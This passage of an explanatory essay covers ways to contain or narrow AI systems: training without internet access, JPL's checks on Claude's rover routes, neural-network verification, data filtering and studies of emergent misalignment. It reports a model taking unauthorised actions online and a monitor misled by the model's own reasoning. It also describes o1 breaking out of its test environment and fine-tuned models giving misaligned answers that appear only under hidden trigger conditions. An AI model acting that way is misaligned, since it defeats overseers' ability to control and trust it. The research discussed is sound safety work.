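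Monitoring the model's reasoning can also fail because, unlike a blocked network connection, it depends on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

Some tests need an internet connection, so blocking it is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

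### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It announced this policy in October 2026 and set it out again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models use a stored copy of the web instead (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI says it cannot isolate them completely yet because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

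*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the November statement in more detail. Three layers of isolation separate the models from the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the layers for weaknesses. If monitoring detects a connection, the system stops the job automatically.

Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In an earlier incident, on 20 September, monitoring detected an unauthorised connection within 15 minutes, but the job continued for about another two and a half hours. The automatic stop matters because the 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide.

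The strict limits apply while OpenAI trains and tests a model. When employees start using it for work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. It has to relax the model's isolation for the tasks that make the model useful.

### A route planner that could not drive

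NASA's JPL found a task where a general model could be useful with very little access. NASA reports that its Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, following routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, then marked waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work.

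Before sending Claude's plan to the rover, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of Perseverance and checked over 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely. An earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in sand in 2009.

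The engineers had to check only the model's route, which was written in a language designed for commanding rovers. They did not have to check how the model worked, so it could be as complicated as its makers liked. They already used the simulator every day, and a bad plan would do no harm as long as they caught it before sending it. An e-mail assistant is harder to supervise this way, because no simulator can determine whether a reply reveals something its reader should not know.

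The drives are weak evidence about attacks because an attacker can't plant instructions in the Martian terrain. Two successful drives are also too few to estimate well how often Claude would plan a dangerous route or how often the checks would miss one. The engineers expect the method to halve their planning time.

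## Narrow and general AI models

JPL's engineers had time to check Claude's route before the rover moved. An aircraft about to hit another has only seconds to turn, so engineers have to establish in advance that the system that selects the turn will select a good one. If that system is a small neural network, they can prove some facts about every output it could produce.

A neural network combines its inputs using numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. Language models are also neural networks, but they are far larger and their task is much less clearly defined.

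### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which they worried was too large for the memory of certified aircraft electronics. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that took up less than 3 MB in total.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype with 45 networks. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. That network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the prototype issues the one with the lowest score.

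Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five numbers can vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof that covered every possible value.

Each network has 300 nodes in six layers. A node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the result if it is positive or 0 if it is not. For anyone who knows which nodes are "on", meaning that they pass on a positive number, the rest is simple algebra. Take a network with one input, x, and two nodes:

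y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The two nodes cannot both be on at once. If only the first is on, y equals x; if only the second is on, y equals −x; and if neither is on, y is 0. Since y is at most 1 in every case, the engineer can prove the bound for infinitely many inputs by checking only a few cases.

With 300 nodes there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It searches for an input that would break the rule, and at first lets some nodes have values that do not match their inputs. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a node into separate "on" and "off" cases only if repeated repairs fail. It also calculates limits on each node's value, which often show whether the node is on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth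 of the nodes was often enough for these limits to settle the rest.

One of the rules they proved is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The rule held for all 42 networks to which it applied, and the proof took just under eight hours.

Other rules gave less clear results. One stated that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score. Reluplex found exceptions in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that these were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So even for networks with five inputs and five outputs, somebody had to judge whether the network or the rule was wrong. Reluplex ran out of time on another rule, which said that a network would never advise a strong turn when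 the aircraft were far apart in height.

The proofs were also slightly weaker than those for the seL4 kernel, because Reluplex rounds numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the rounding errors were not a guarantee.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It still cites ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. Verification tools can themselves be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports 437 cases in which one tool gave an incorrect result or did not supply a required counterexample. The organisers' longer-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

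### What would a language model's specification say?

Engineers cannot do the same for a general language model because they lack the precise descriptions of correct behavior that ACAS Xu's developers had. Those developers could express a rule as a few inequalities, such as a distance above one limit and a speed below another. They also had the original table, which gave the right advice for each situation it listed. The number of possible inputs is not the obstacle, since ACAS Xu's inputs are also too numerous to list and the proofs still cover them.

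Nobody has such a table for a language model. A developer can specify that the model must never print a certain password, and ordinary software can enforce that. The rule "never help anyone break into a computer" is much harder to specify precisely. An administrator can use an explanation of a security flaw to fix it, and an intruder can use the same explanation to exploit it. The right answer can depend on who is asking and what they will do next, neither of which is in the model's input.

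*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) observes that attempts to draw such boundaries usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. A faster verifier would therefore not be enough for a general model, because engineers would still have to decide what to prove.

### Leaving knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried a restriction that does not need a full specification. They removed text about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model would never learn about it. They focused on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little further training (fine-tuning).

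The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used a public test of related but harmless knowledge to measure what the models knew about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of key terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, they had a small model review the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

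Measuring the filtered models' ignorance was difficult because the test could be partly gamed. Each question had four choices, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

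The researchers then attacked their own models. They compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | The model stayed ignorant | The protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
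| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | The model used the passage | The model resisted |
| Fine-tuning and then giving it the passage | Failed | Failed |

Filtering protects better against people who alter the model. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is not expensive, but the attacker also needs good training material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

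The third row matters more for an agent, because a search tool can supply the missing passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, makes the same point about models that gain abilities through outside tools. A model with narrow knowledge can therefore become broader when somebody connects it to the internet. This can be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search, which applies the principle of least privilege to facts.

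These models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how model size affects filtering. Removing individual tokens about medicine from the training data harmed the models' other abilities less than removing whole documents did. The method worked better as the models grew. For the largest model, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

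Both experiments removed knowledge that comes mainly from recognisable documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on tendencies that do not require exact facts, such as producing abusive text. They cite other studies in which models trained without such text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder subject to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during training. The company traced the increase to security material scattered through its general data and to security tasks among its training exercises. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

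Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for several models:

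| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points over K3. With it, the score still rose by 47.7, so the released model kept

47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 83%

of the improvement. The share of tasks it failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow down an attacker who had only one target. An attacker with many targets would hardly notice.

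AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more limited aim than making the model harmless. By its own figures, the company succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have outscored. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own old software.

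The result does not show that filtering always fails for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues trained a new model from scratch, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed material only from the later training. But a model that can find an ordinary bug, understand how memory works and write a program to test its ideas already has most of the skills an exploit requires. Similarly, the debloating tools that damaged programs could not cleanly separate one function's code from another's.

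*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, with attack and defence in computer security as its example of closely connected skills. It also includes the question of whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from data that every filter would accept as harmless.

### When narrow training has broad effects

A company might instead fine-tune a general model on a single job, hoping to make it narrow. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on a wide range of others. They trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. In these examples, the user had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

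Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had been in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs outside code. The researchers reproduced the original result, then trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a company checking its training data is more likely to miss the subtle errors.

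Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples into the training data often hides misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

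The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. This rose to 22.3% when it was also told to put each answer into a template that looked like code. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect either.

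A tester who tried only the standard questions would have approved these models. A road trip and a fishing trip seem like the same kind of test case, but the model behaved differently in each.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the change narrow by varying the training schedule. They looked for a version of the model that had learned its task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing example.

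These experiments show that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. They all used deliberately bad data, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their own as small-scale and artificial, so they do not show that a model trained on correctly sorted e-mail would become harmful. Fine-tuning also does not necessarily remove other abilities. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, did as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness. An ACAS Xu network, by contrast, is narrow because its only possible outputs are five scores.

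### The case for building narrow AI

If developers cannot reliably make a general model narrow afterwards, they could build narrow systems from the start. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes how such systems might provide most of what people want from general AI. Drexler imagines a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. People could combine the services for larger projects and use some of them to develop new ones. The collection could do almost anything, although no single system would need to pursue long-term goals of its own.

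Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and is easier to control. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power available to the largest systems and to impose the strictest liability on those that combine all three.

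The same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different system, which they call Scientist AI. It would know about many subjects but have no goals in the world. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, including the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm. Software could then block the action if the estimate was too high. The system would have general knowledge but a narrow role, so the case for it does not depend on removing dangerous facts.

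All three proposals would make it easier to describe what a system is allowed to do. They would also give people a chance to check an answer before it is used, as JPL's engineers did with Claude's route.

### Whether narrow systems can compete

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will not settle for "tool AIs", which only provide information for people to act on. Branwen expects them to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act by themselves. An agent can try something, see what happens and decide what to learn next, while a tool has to wait for a person to do each of these.

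Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company had K3.1 Pro build a simulation of a walking human. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. The model ran experiments, diagnosed their failures and changed the controller, and after 167 rounds of work the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. When one method of improving the arm movements did not work, the model tested how the simulator behaved. A person could have run each experiment on the model's advice, but much more slowly.

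*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, also argues that developers may get agents even when they want tools, because training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it act more like an agent. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. Developers also have little commercial reason to resist this tendency, because customers want agents.

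There is some evidence that general models are also catching up with specialised ones at the specialists' own tasks. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, a version of the company's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold. Moonshot also reports that training K3.1 Pro on hundreds of subjects together improved its results in all of them, but it did not compare the model with ones trained on a single subject. A general model that does well in a mathematics contest may still be too large, slow or unpredictable to control an aircraft.

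Branwen's argument is about which systems people will choose, so it does not contradict the claim that narrow systems are safer. Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post also raises the more practical problem that once somebody has built capable and well-behaved AI, others could use the same methods to build agents that behave badly. Aguirre's legal limits are meant to prevent this, but they would work only if governments could enforce them widely.

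Regulation can also affect whether a narrow or a general system succeeds. An aircraft maker cannot sell a collision-avoidance system that regulators refuse to certify. Katz and colleagues wrote that proving certain wrong alerts cannot occur was essential for certification, and this favours a network small enough for such proofs. An office assistant needs no such certification, so its maker has more reason to add abilities.

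A general model can help to build a narrow one, so the choice is not always between one general system and many narrow ones. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a general language model with 70 billion weights, to draw up the list of key terms for their filter. The small model that reviewed the documents was trained only to recognise the unwanted biology. It could misjudge a document, but its only output was a score for each one.
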